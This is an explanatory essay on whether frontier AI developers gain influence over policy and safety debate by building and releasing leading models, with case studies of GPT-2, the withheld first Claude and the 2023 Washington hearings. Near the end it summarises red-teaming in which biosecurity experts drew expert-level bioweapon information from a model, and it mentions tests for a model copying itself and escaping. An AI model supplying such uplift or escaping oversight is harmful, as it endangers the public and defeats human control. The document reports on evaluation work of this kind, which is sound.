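# How releasing capable AI products affects a developer's influence on policy and safety debate

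## The argument that a developer must build leading AI to be heard

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train artificial intelligence (AI) models, large computer programs that learn from data and can write text, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. These companies sell AI and also take part in the public argument over how to govern it. Their executives testify before legislatures and their staff comment on draft laws. Several have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own.

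The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were unusual in describing their own product as potentially dangerous from early on. Two kinds of danger come up repeatedly. Misuse is people using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks. Loss of control is AI systems causing harm by acting outside the control of those responsible for them. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Work on alignment mainly guards against loss of control.

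Anyone who believes all this and still builds leading models should explain why. One explanation is that governments and the public listen to the people who build AI, so people who care about safety should be among them.

### From a model to a safer policy

The argument has four steps. A developer trains a leading model. It releases the model, which shows customers, journalists and officials what AI can now do. The resulting attention and revenue lead governments to consult the developer. The developer then uses its influence to press for safety rules and research that officials would otherwise neglect. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The last is the most vulnerable, because a company that governments consult has many other things to ask for.

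The best-known statement of this argument is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The company wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal effectively with AI's impact on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." It gave no evidence for this. OpenAI did not claim in the Charter that it had to release its models to be heard, and elsewhere in the document it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

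The plan to build a laboratory first and advocate afterward predates the Charter. In June 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, was planning the laboratory with Elon Musk and also had a letter on AI regulation. His emails in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection drawn largely from court documents, show that he wanted to hold the letter back until the laboratory was under way. He could then present it as the thoughts of someone doing the work, and he suspected that more people would support it. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, gave Musk a different account of OpenAI's strength: "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." That is a claim about credibility, meaning others' readiness to believe what a developer says about AI, as distinct from the developer's power to make them act.

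The Charter also limited this argument by saying that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. On this reading, OpenAI treated its place at the frontier as a means to an end that it could give up.

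Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), contains no counterpart to either passage. He calls OpenAI "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago" and wants democratic processes, not only AI laboratories, to settle the key decisions. He bases his case for release on iterative deployment, which Fortune (2025) explained as releasing systems, learning from how people use them and refining the safety measures accordingly. Altman adds that society needs time to get used to each new level of capability. This is a reason to release models even if officials never consult the company.

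### Anthropic's different ground

People who discuss the argument most often have Anthropic in mind, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. But Anthropic's main early justification was the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It gave the fullest version in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it wrote that this need was a major reason for its existence.

Safety researchers need to work on large models for four reasons. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and its own Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Researchers must also find out how safety methods and properties change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous,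 only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic argued in a footnote that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who want to retrain a model or examine its inner workings have to develop it in-house.

Influence on policy is secondary in this argument. Anthropic hoped to give policymakers useful research and, if alignment proved practically unsolvable, to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It also acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of the technology it was worried about.

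If *Core views* is right that the research needs frontier models, a frontier developer with no political influence could still justify itself by its research. Meetings with ministers would not be evidence that the research needs those models. The research argument also does not require a product, at least in principle, because a company can train a model and study it without selling it, as Anthropic did for a time with the first version of its model Claude.

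By 2026 Anthropic was openly linking its commercial success to its influence. *Claude's Constitution*, the company's statement of how it wants its models to behave, says that commercial success pays for frontier research and gives Anthropic more influence over how the field develops, both through government policy and through the standards that other companies follow. Anthropic also describes its strategy as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the place to others. Critics reply that a new competitor at the frontier speeds up the race, and so helps to bring about the arrival of powerful AI that the bet takes as given.

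Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that a developer can have influence without private conversations with officials. He has said in an interview that a company that competes successfully while behaving safely pulls the rest of the industry in the same direction. It affects what regulators expect, where talented people want to work and what customers demand, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top." Anthropic's main tool for this was its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar pledges and eventually inspire binding regulation. This argument depends on commercial success, since a safe company that was going out of business would have little influence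 on the industry.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that a race to the top puts pressure on developers to be safer. But Adler (2025) argues in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* that this pressure does not ensure that every developer acts safely. One careless developer can do the damage, and Meta took 17 months longer than Anthropic to publish a safety framework. Adler wants to pair the race to the top with "lifting up the floor," meaning rules for the slowest developers. His objection is compatible with Amodei's hope that good practice will become law, but it makes that law necessary.

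### The seat at the table

People who worry about AI safety disagree about how strong the argument from influence is, and even about how common it is. In a 2026 online discussion, one of them asked whether others had heard the argument that safety-minded frontier developers are good to have because they will get a seat at the table with regulators, who take major companies more seriously than small ones or activists. He wanted to know whether enough people believed it to make a rebuttal worth writing. Several had heard it, and one had used it himself, but another could not recall hearing it. Another reply described Amodei's race to the top as a similar but slightly different claim. The replies suggest that people make the argument more in conversation than in print, but there were too few to establish how widely it is believed.

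The sharpest reply was that developers have a conflict of interest. The objector wrote that the companies had described themselves as safety research organisations, and that sympathetic observers had accepted this description before they noticed the conflict. Developers would then use what only they know about their models to dismiss everyone else in the debate, cite foreign rivals whenever someone proposed a constraint, and end up regulating themselves. This outcome is usually called regulatory capture, meaning policy that serves the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without anyone being cynical, because investors expect a return and a policy team that campaigned for a rule that would ruin its employer's next product would soon be replaced.

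Another participant thought the argument was good in principle but didn't fit Anthropic, because the company had not pushed for a coordinated pause in AI development. That complaint is now partly out of date. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has argued the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, though Anthropic's argument stops short of asking anyone to use that option.

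Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to influence AI's development from outside the industry, and that some of the research he cared about would have more impact there. His choice is only one case, but it counts against the idea that working inside the industry is always better. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei, who stayed in the industry, admitted that his company struggles to balance safety against commercial pressure.

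### Capability, release and size

The phrase "building leading AI" conflates having a capable model, releasing it, and being a large company. These tend to go together because training is expensive. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk, the organisation realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to go from 600 of the specialised chips used for training to 5,000 as soon as possible. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. An organisation that wants a capable model therefore soon needs a lot of capital, and investors generally want it to have something to sell.

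The argument depends heavily on whether a developer's influence comes from its model's capability, the model's release, or the company's size. If capability is enough, a developer can show its model to a few officials and keep it off the market. If release is necessary, the public has to see the model in use. If the influence comes mostly from size, it is the same kind that other large companies have. Economists who measure corporate political power add up campaign contributions, lobbying, politically useful charity, employees' votes and personal connections, all of which an oil company has. A safety-minded AI developer that relied on these would be making an ordinary case for corporate lobbying, with an added promise of good intentions.

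Developers also release models for reasons other than being heard on policy and safety. In an October 2022 email, which Willison (2026) quotes from a trial exhibit, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He wanted to do this before OpenAI's rival Stability or someone else did. He wrote that the release would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

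The form of release matters as well, since it decides who can check what a developer claims.

| Form | Who gets the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone, as a product or through a paid interface | Restrict or withdraw it |
| Limited release | Only organisations that the developer chooses | Restrict it, withdraw it or admit more users |
| Staged release | The public, in steps, with smaller or safer versions first | Stop before the next step |
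| Open-weight release | Anyone, who can download, run and modify it | Very little, because copies remain in circulation |
| Private demonstration | Nobody; officials watch it work in a meeting | Everything |

The "weights" of an open-weight model are its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Thousands of outsiders can test such a model, whereas officials who attend a private demonstration depend largely on the developer's own account of what they saw.

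### Four levels of influence

A developer can have four levels of influence on policy. Suppose it wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. If a Senate committee invites its chief executive to testify, the developer has access, the first level, which covers any invitation, consultation or request for testimony. If the senators then spend most of their time on the burden of fifty different state laws and hardly any on what the models might do, the developer has achieved agenda-setting, which means it has helped to decide which problems and remedies people discuss. If its preferred wording appears in the bill, it has drafting influence, which also covers the wording of orders and commitments. It has outcome influence, the fourth level, if its efforts cause the bill to pass, or cause a rule it dislikes to fail or be withdrawn.

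Access is the easiest level of influence to document, but it is the weakest evidence of any further influence, because legislators also invite people to criticize them. Influence on drafting leaves traces in successive versions of a text, but a matching phrase may only mean that the officials and the company had read the same experts. Showing influence on outcomes requires knowing why votes went as they did, and the participants rarely agree about that.

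None of the levels measures whether a developer's influence makes the public safer. The developer in the example could reach all four and leave the public safer or less safe, depending on what the federal law put in place of the state laws.

### What serious engagement with alignment would look like

The argument is that a developer will use its influence for safety, so testing it requires some measure of whether the developer did. Speeches can't show this, because they require almost no sacrifice. It is more useful to rank actions by how much the actor must give up to take them, and this ranking applies to governments as well as companies.

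The weakest response to concerns about AI risk is a statement, such as a minister calling loss of control a serious risk or a company signing an open letter. Committing staff, money and computing power is stronger, for instance through a public institute with researchers who can test frontier models. Binding duties are stronger still, because someone can enforce them against a developer that has changed its mind. The strongest response is for a developer to delay or give up something valuable, or for a government to accept an economic loss, because the alignment problem remains unsolved.

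A promise of restraint is among the weakest signals a developer can send until the developer keeps it. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist a safer rival would have required about as large a sacrifice as a company can make. By 2026 the pledge was no longer in the company's statement of principles, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) pointed out.

Measures also differ in which danger they address. A rule that keeps criminals away from a model with hacking skills reduces misuse risk, but it may do nothing to make the model pursue what its developers intend. Officials find misuse easier to grasp because it resembles crimes they already know, so a release could change policy a lot without making models any better aligned.

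Five questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. What did the developer show, and to whom?
2. What access followed?
3. Which law, order or commitment changed, and in which words?
4. Whom did the change favour?
5. What would probably have happened without the release?

The fifth is the hardest, and supporters of the argument tend to skip it. A rule that follows a release may already have been under consideration for a year. If the developer had held back, a rival might have released a similar model a few months later, had the same effect on the legislature, and testified in the developer's place. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened, but the clues include drafts that predate the release, similar rules in countries where the developer had no presence, and what scientists or campaigners with nothing to sell obtained from the same officials at about the same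 time.

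## Two models held back: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude in 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept a leading language model from the public on safety grounds. OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would not release GPT-2 and then discussed the decision in public for nine months. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not say until March 2023 that it had held the model back. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark took part in both decisions, having helped write the GPT-2 announcement before co-founding Anthropic.

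### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening passage for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half of GPT-2's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires under water. OpenAI still withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version instead.

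OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected a delay to at least limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss when to publish such work. It also asked governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress.

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for further releases and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second of four versions. The sizes below come from OpenAI's own account of the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Synced (2019) dates the final release to 5 November.

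| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published or did with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions; larger versions shared with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

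### Publicity, and what OpenAI learned about misuse

Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI let a few news outlets try a demonstration while most researchers had only the small version of GPT-2. The coverage made the company much better known. MIT Technology Review wrote in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that OpenAI had "catapulted itself into the public eye."

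A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted largely negatively. Many thought the model was nothing special and saw no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Packt Hub collected some of the complaints, including one from the researcher Mark Riedl, who wrote that OpenAI had done good work but had inflated its importance by keeping others from replicating it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding the model, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

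OpenAI's motives are hard to establish. The press demonstration and the recruitment pitch at the end of the announcement fit the charge that it was seeking publicity. Its conduct over the next nine months fits that charge less well, because it went to the trouble of negotiating agreements with four research institutions to study the larger versions after it had already attracted attention.

Some of the partners' results supported the original worry. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detection program caught about 95% of the largest version's output, a rate the company considered too low to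 rely on alone.

Nobody found much actual misuse of GPT-2, and OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of it in November. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and seen discussions of misusing the model, though the participants seemed to understand little about the technology. The researchers attributed these discussions to the media attention that followed the February announcement, and by mid-May the discussions had declined. The publicity that won OpenAI an audience had therefore also drawn would-be abusers' attention to GPT-2. The company acknowledged that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals well, the groups most able to use the model.

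By November, withholding the full GPT-2 model kept little from the public. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, two Brown University students had published their version, and other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it released the full model partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

In March 2025 OpenAI described the episode differently, writing that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected general AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, disagreed. Nolan quotes him as saying that none of the caution was based on that assumption, and that the gradual release foreshadowed OpenAI's current practice of learning from deployment. The 2019 announcement supports him on the motive, since it discusses fake news and spam at length and never mentions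 a sudden leap, but it supports him less on the method, because OpenAI had not yet announced any stages. Brundage also objected that the new account made concerns look alarmist unless someone could prove an imminent danger. This is awkward for a developer that hopes to gain credibility from restraint, because six years later OpenAI was citing its own best-known act of caution as excessive.

### Congress, a new law and publication norms

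On 13 June 2019 Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified before the House Intelligence Committee. OpenAI had already been testifying to Congress for years, so this is weak evidence that GPT-2 gained it access. Brockman spoke at a 2016 hearing (*Statement of Greg Brockman*) that The Register (2016) called the Senate's first on AI. Clark advised a House subcommittee in April 2018 (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018), and Brockman was on the witness list for another House hearing that June (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). OpenAI had no major product at the time of any of these hearings.

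GPT-2 probably did help make Clark a natural witness on this subject. *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), the transcript of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing, shows that the committee called it to discuss deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made forgeries of real people. The chairman, Adam Schiff, played several fake videos and spoke about a crudely altered video of Nancy Pelosi that had just spread on Facebook. In his opening remarks, he mentioned machine-written text as one scenario, with a "troll farm" flooding social media with false stories. He put his first questions to two other witnesses, a law professor and a disinformation specialist.

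*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) discussed GPT-2 at greater length, presenting staged release and research partnerships as prototype norms that OpenAI was trying to spread. Clark asked the government to measure progress in synthetic media, fund research on detecting it and consider holding competitions for detection tools. He thought large-scale regulation might become necessary later. Two weeks after this testimony, he told the House science committee that the country needed something like a public weather service for AI, to track its progress and effects. Measurement was already one of his main themes in April 2018, so GPT-2 gave him a new example to support a request he had made before.

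WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) reports that the annual defence bill, which became law in December, called for a study of foreign governments' use of deepfakes, required notice to Congress when such deepfakes targeted American elections, and set up a prize for detection technology. The law also defines "machine-generated text" (United States Code, 2019). The prize and the definition are the closest thing in this case to influence on the drafting of a law, because Clark had suggested competitions and GPT-2 was the best-known text generator.

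The link is weak, though. Legislators had reason to worry about fake videos regardless of GPT-2. David Doermann, another witness in June, had run a programme on detecting manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the government could have got the idea of supporting such work from him or many others. The measures WilmerHale describes also gave tasks to the government and placed no limits on what developers could release. Congress then reduced the reporting duty in 2022 by removing the requirement for annual follow-ups, according to a later edition of the United States Code.

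OpenAI had a clearer effect on other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model, and the software company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits, began a project on responsible publication with OpenAI's help. OpenAI had set the agenda within a profession that had treated openness as the default. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

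The norm did not become firmly established. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, found only minor successes in changing how researchers shared their work, and slow progress overall. One developer's delay achieves little if others publish or if its own model leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

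OpenAI had also picked the partners who would check its work, and testers who depend on a company for early access have a reason not to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral board to decide who gets access during a staged release. This would have brought OpenAI's voluntary practice closer to oversight.

### The quiet decision on Claude

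According to the journalist Karen Hao, after GPT-2 Amodei argued inside OpenAI that it should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Anthropic treated its first Claude similarly. In March 2023, it briefly disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* that it had trained the model in spring 2022, chosen to use it for safety research, and begun deploying it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

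Anthropic held back for a different reason than OpenAI had in 2019. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it was cautious even about demonstrating what its models could do. On this reasoning, publicly refusing to release a model would have partly defeated the purpose, because news of a better model encourages others to build one. The GPT-2 case partly supports this. OpenAI published the design and described the results, and several groups replicated the model within six months.

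These two cases suggest that a developer attracts attention if it announces that it is holding a model back, and loses its position if it holds one back without saying so. The first claim is plausible, since OpenAI's earlier GPT model, which it had not publicly withheld, had drawn little notice. But GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger and wrote far better, so some of the attention would have come anyway.

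By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and OpenAI became the company most people associated with the new technology. It is less clear that Anthropic lost influence on policy. In April 2022, when it had no product on the market, its co-founder Clark received a seat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. In May 2023, two months after Claude's launch, the White House invited Amodei to a meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This access was more prominent, but ChatGPT had by then made officials eager to talk to every leading developer. Claude's launch may have mattered only because it confirmed that Anthropic was one of them. A year later, Anthropic was presenting its models as the best available, whatever position it had lost.

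### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Holding back a model could still impress people who heard about it privately, even if the public never did. Several of them came to believe that Anthropic had a general policy of not advancing the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood this to be an explicit commitment. A writer who spoke with Amodei in October 2022 came away thinking that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and wait for a competitor before going further. Amodei had already said something similar in public in March 2022, when he argued on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than other organisations'.

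In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as outperforming its rivals. Critics replied that either the advertising was misleading or Anthropic had pushed the frontier after letting people believe it would not. They also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up." They doubted that a company could raise billions while planning to sell an inferior product, and suspected that Anthropic's vagueness about its intentions had helped it recruit engineers who did not want to join a race.

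Anthropic's defenders disputed that the company had made such a promise or broken it. One employee wrote that he had looked into its strategy before joining and never concluded that it would stay behind the frontier, only that it would think carefully about each release. Other employees said that restraint had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. Defenders also doubted that Claude 3 had moved the frontier much, since it was roughly level with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They also argued that the pitch was compatible with the private assurances, because a company can train a model that is far ahead and not release it.

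Several replies relied on the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which based Anthropic's limits on its safeguards rather than on what competitors had released. Critics answered that readers who already believed in the earlier policy would have had no reason to think the new one replaced it.

The written record supports the company. *Core views* warned that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying systems far behind the frontier, and said Anthropic was planning commitments that depended on meeting safety standards. Private accounts support the critics, at least on the narrower point that Amodei left informed listeners with a false expectation and Anthropic did little to correct it. But these accounts don't establish that he made a promise, and an honest change of plan after ChatGPT would explain much of the same evidence.

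Anthropic had published no policy on staying behind the frontier, so outsiders had no text to judge Claude 3 against. For GPT-2, they could refer to OpenAI's February 2019 promise to discuss its strategy again within six months. OpenAI published its report that August.

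## Washington in 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first federal rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Between those dates, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met at least 100 members of Congress, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and a biochemist showed officials a box of test tubes he had put together with a chatbot's help. ChatGPT is the strongest candidate for a public release that got its developer heard in Washington. Officials also saw several private demonstrations that year, so the influence of the public release can be compared with theirs.

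### Altman's demonstrations to Congress

OpenAI sent Ilya Sutskever to demonstrate its image generator DALL-E to lawmakers in 2021, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). The visit does not seem to have made AI a pressing issue. Axios reported that Congress recognized the implications of such models only after ChatGPT came out.

In January 2023 Altman spoke to members of Congress at an off-the-record breakfast organised by the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that hosts policy discussions. He previewed GPT-4, a stronger model that was not released to the public until March, and said OpenAI had built it with better security features. On the evening of 15 May he demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 House members at a buffet dinner. He asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Representative Ted Lieu, then a speech for Representative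 Mike Johnson to introduce the bill. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) quotes one person in the room who described the members as "riveted."

At the January breakfast, members of Congress saw an unreleased model, though they could not check what Altman told them about its security features. The dinner guests could have typed the same requests at home for free, so the dinner mainly added Altman's presence. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to a chief executive giving "a magic show" to his future regulators the night before a hearing.

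The difference between 2021 and 2023 suggests that the public release made the private demonstrations more effective, because lawmakers already knew that ChatGPT mattered before they saw them. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT could draft a bill, which made it more obviously relevant to a legislator's work than an image generator.

### The hearing of 16 May and the licensing proposal

The next morning Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had joined a call for a six-month pause in developing stronger models. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, opened with a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly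 powerful’ A.I. systems* that Blumenthal also said in his opening remarks, before Altman testified, that companies should have to test their systems and disclose known risks before releasing them.

Altman's main proposal, as reported in PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), was an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could take a licence away from a company that broke safety standards. In an exchange recorded in HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, Senator John Kennedy asked him for specifics, and Altman said the licence should cover any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities." He also wanted standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. When Kennedy asked whether he might run the agency himself,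 Altman replied that he loved his current job.

The senators were unusually friendly. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them," according to Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*. Fung attributed the friendliness to Altman's request for regulation and to good timing, since OpenAI had not yet had a major public mishap. Many legislators also regretted having shielded online platforms from liability in the 1990s and did not want to repeat the mistake.

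Altman gained credibility by asking for rules that would bind his own company. But a general request for regulation places little burden on a company until somebody writes the rule, and the proposed licence might even have helped OpenAI. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that licensing and testing could benefit established companies. Marcus, who also wanted a new agency, warned that the industry might capture it. Blumenthal cautioned that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger" and shut out responsible newcomers. He gave Altman as an example of such a newcomer, although Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

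Licensing got onto the agenda in September, when Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for legislation. R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) describes it as including a new AI agency and licences for high-powered systems. Altman had publicly asked both men for an agency and licensing four months earlier, which is fair evidence that he helped set the agenda. He was not the only source of these ideas. The economist Anton Korinek had argued for an agency to regulate advanced AI in December 2021, a year before most legislators had heard of OpenAI.

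Congress never enacted the licence. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) found that lawmakers moved from talk of a new agency early in the year to a sector-by-sector approach by the end. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had reason to welcome that change. If its account is right, Congress finished the year closer to Montgomery's position than to Altman's. Montgomery, whose company, IBM, had no product nearly as famous as ChatGPT, had asked for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

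### Bills, mentions and hearings

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* has the best figures on political attention, based on a search of legislative records for the words "artificial intelligence."

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 |
| AI bills proposed in US states | 61 | 150 |
| AI-related US federal regulations | 16 | 25 |
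| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| AI bills that became law in 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

Attention to AI rose sharply, but the number of new laws fell. Congress passed one of its 181 AI bills. Stanford HAI wrote that the increase in American bills was "likely" a response to public awareness of AI and the capabilities of systems such as ChatGPT. That explanation is reasonable, but the totals don't prove it, because members of Congress tend to introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year term, and 2023 was a first year.

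The size of the increase also depends on who counts. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, found at least 75 AI bills in 2021 and 2022 combined, fewer than Stanford HAI found in 2022 alone. Six became law. It found at least 40 more by June 2023, none of which had become law. That is about twice the earlier monthly rate, so both counts show an increase.

Chamber of Progress analysed 28 hearings on AI in 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* reported that eight more hearings and three Senate briefings followed Altman's testimony. These figures show that Congress was busy with AI that year, but without a matching count for 2022, they don't show whether the number of hearings rose.

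None of the counts can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of Altman's campaign, which began within weeks of the launch, or OpenAI's effect from that of other companies. In February 2023 The New York Times put on its front page a columnist's strange conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft is unlikely to have planned as a demonstration. A former congressional staffer writing for the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics recalled the attention the conversation drew in Congress.

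The content of the debate changed too. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023) compared the new bills with those of the previous Congress and found that the major shift was the framing of risks as "near-term" or "existential". Altman had helped cause this shift by talking about both kinds of risk. His warnings annoyed some congressional offices, which told Axios that the warnings distracted from discrimination and job losses.

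### A box of test tubes

In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to a secure building next to the White House to brief officials on how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. He brought a small black box, and a chatbot had told him what to put in it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reported that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, a podcast about the briefing, described the officials as alarmed.

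Rocco Casagrande ran Gryphon Scientific, a firm that advises on biological safety. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he told a Senate forum that Anthropic had originally approached the firm to test its models, and that Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February 2023. His statement does not establish that Anthropic arranged the White House briefing. However, Anthropic wrote in July 2023, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), that it was briefing the government on the test results.

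The tests were a form of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a system. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's model through a special interface, without the monitoring used on its public products. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed information at an expert level, though infrequently in most areas. Larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that the added danger was "likely small today" but growing fast, and could become real within two or three years. It also found that automatic filters and changes in training reduced harmful answers.

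In his statement, Casagrande explained why he was worried about a danger that was still small. His team had also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. He wrote that if he had done the study a year before, he would probably have concluded that the risk was low.

Casagrande acknowledged a large gap in the evidence, since a model can give a correct answer without being more help than a search engine. In an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Gryphon, some teams planned an attack on paper with a chatbot and others had only the internet. The chatbot teams planned the operational side significantly better, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the scientific side, and few teams took part. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023)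 quoted biosecurity scholars who thought the AI companies underestimated the practical skill that such work requires. One of them, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union.

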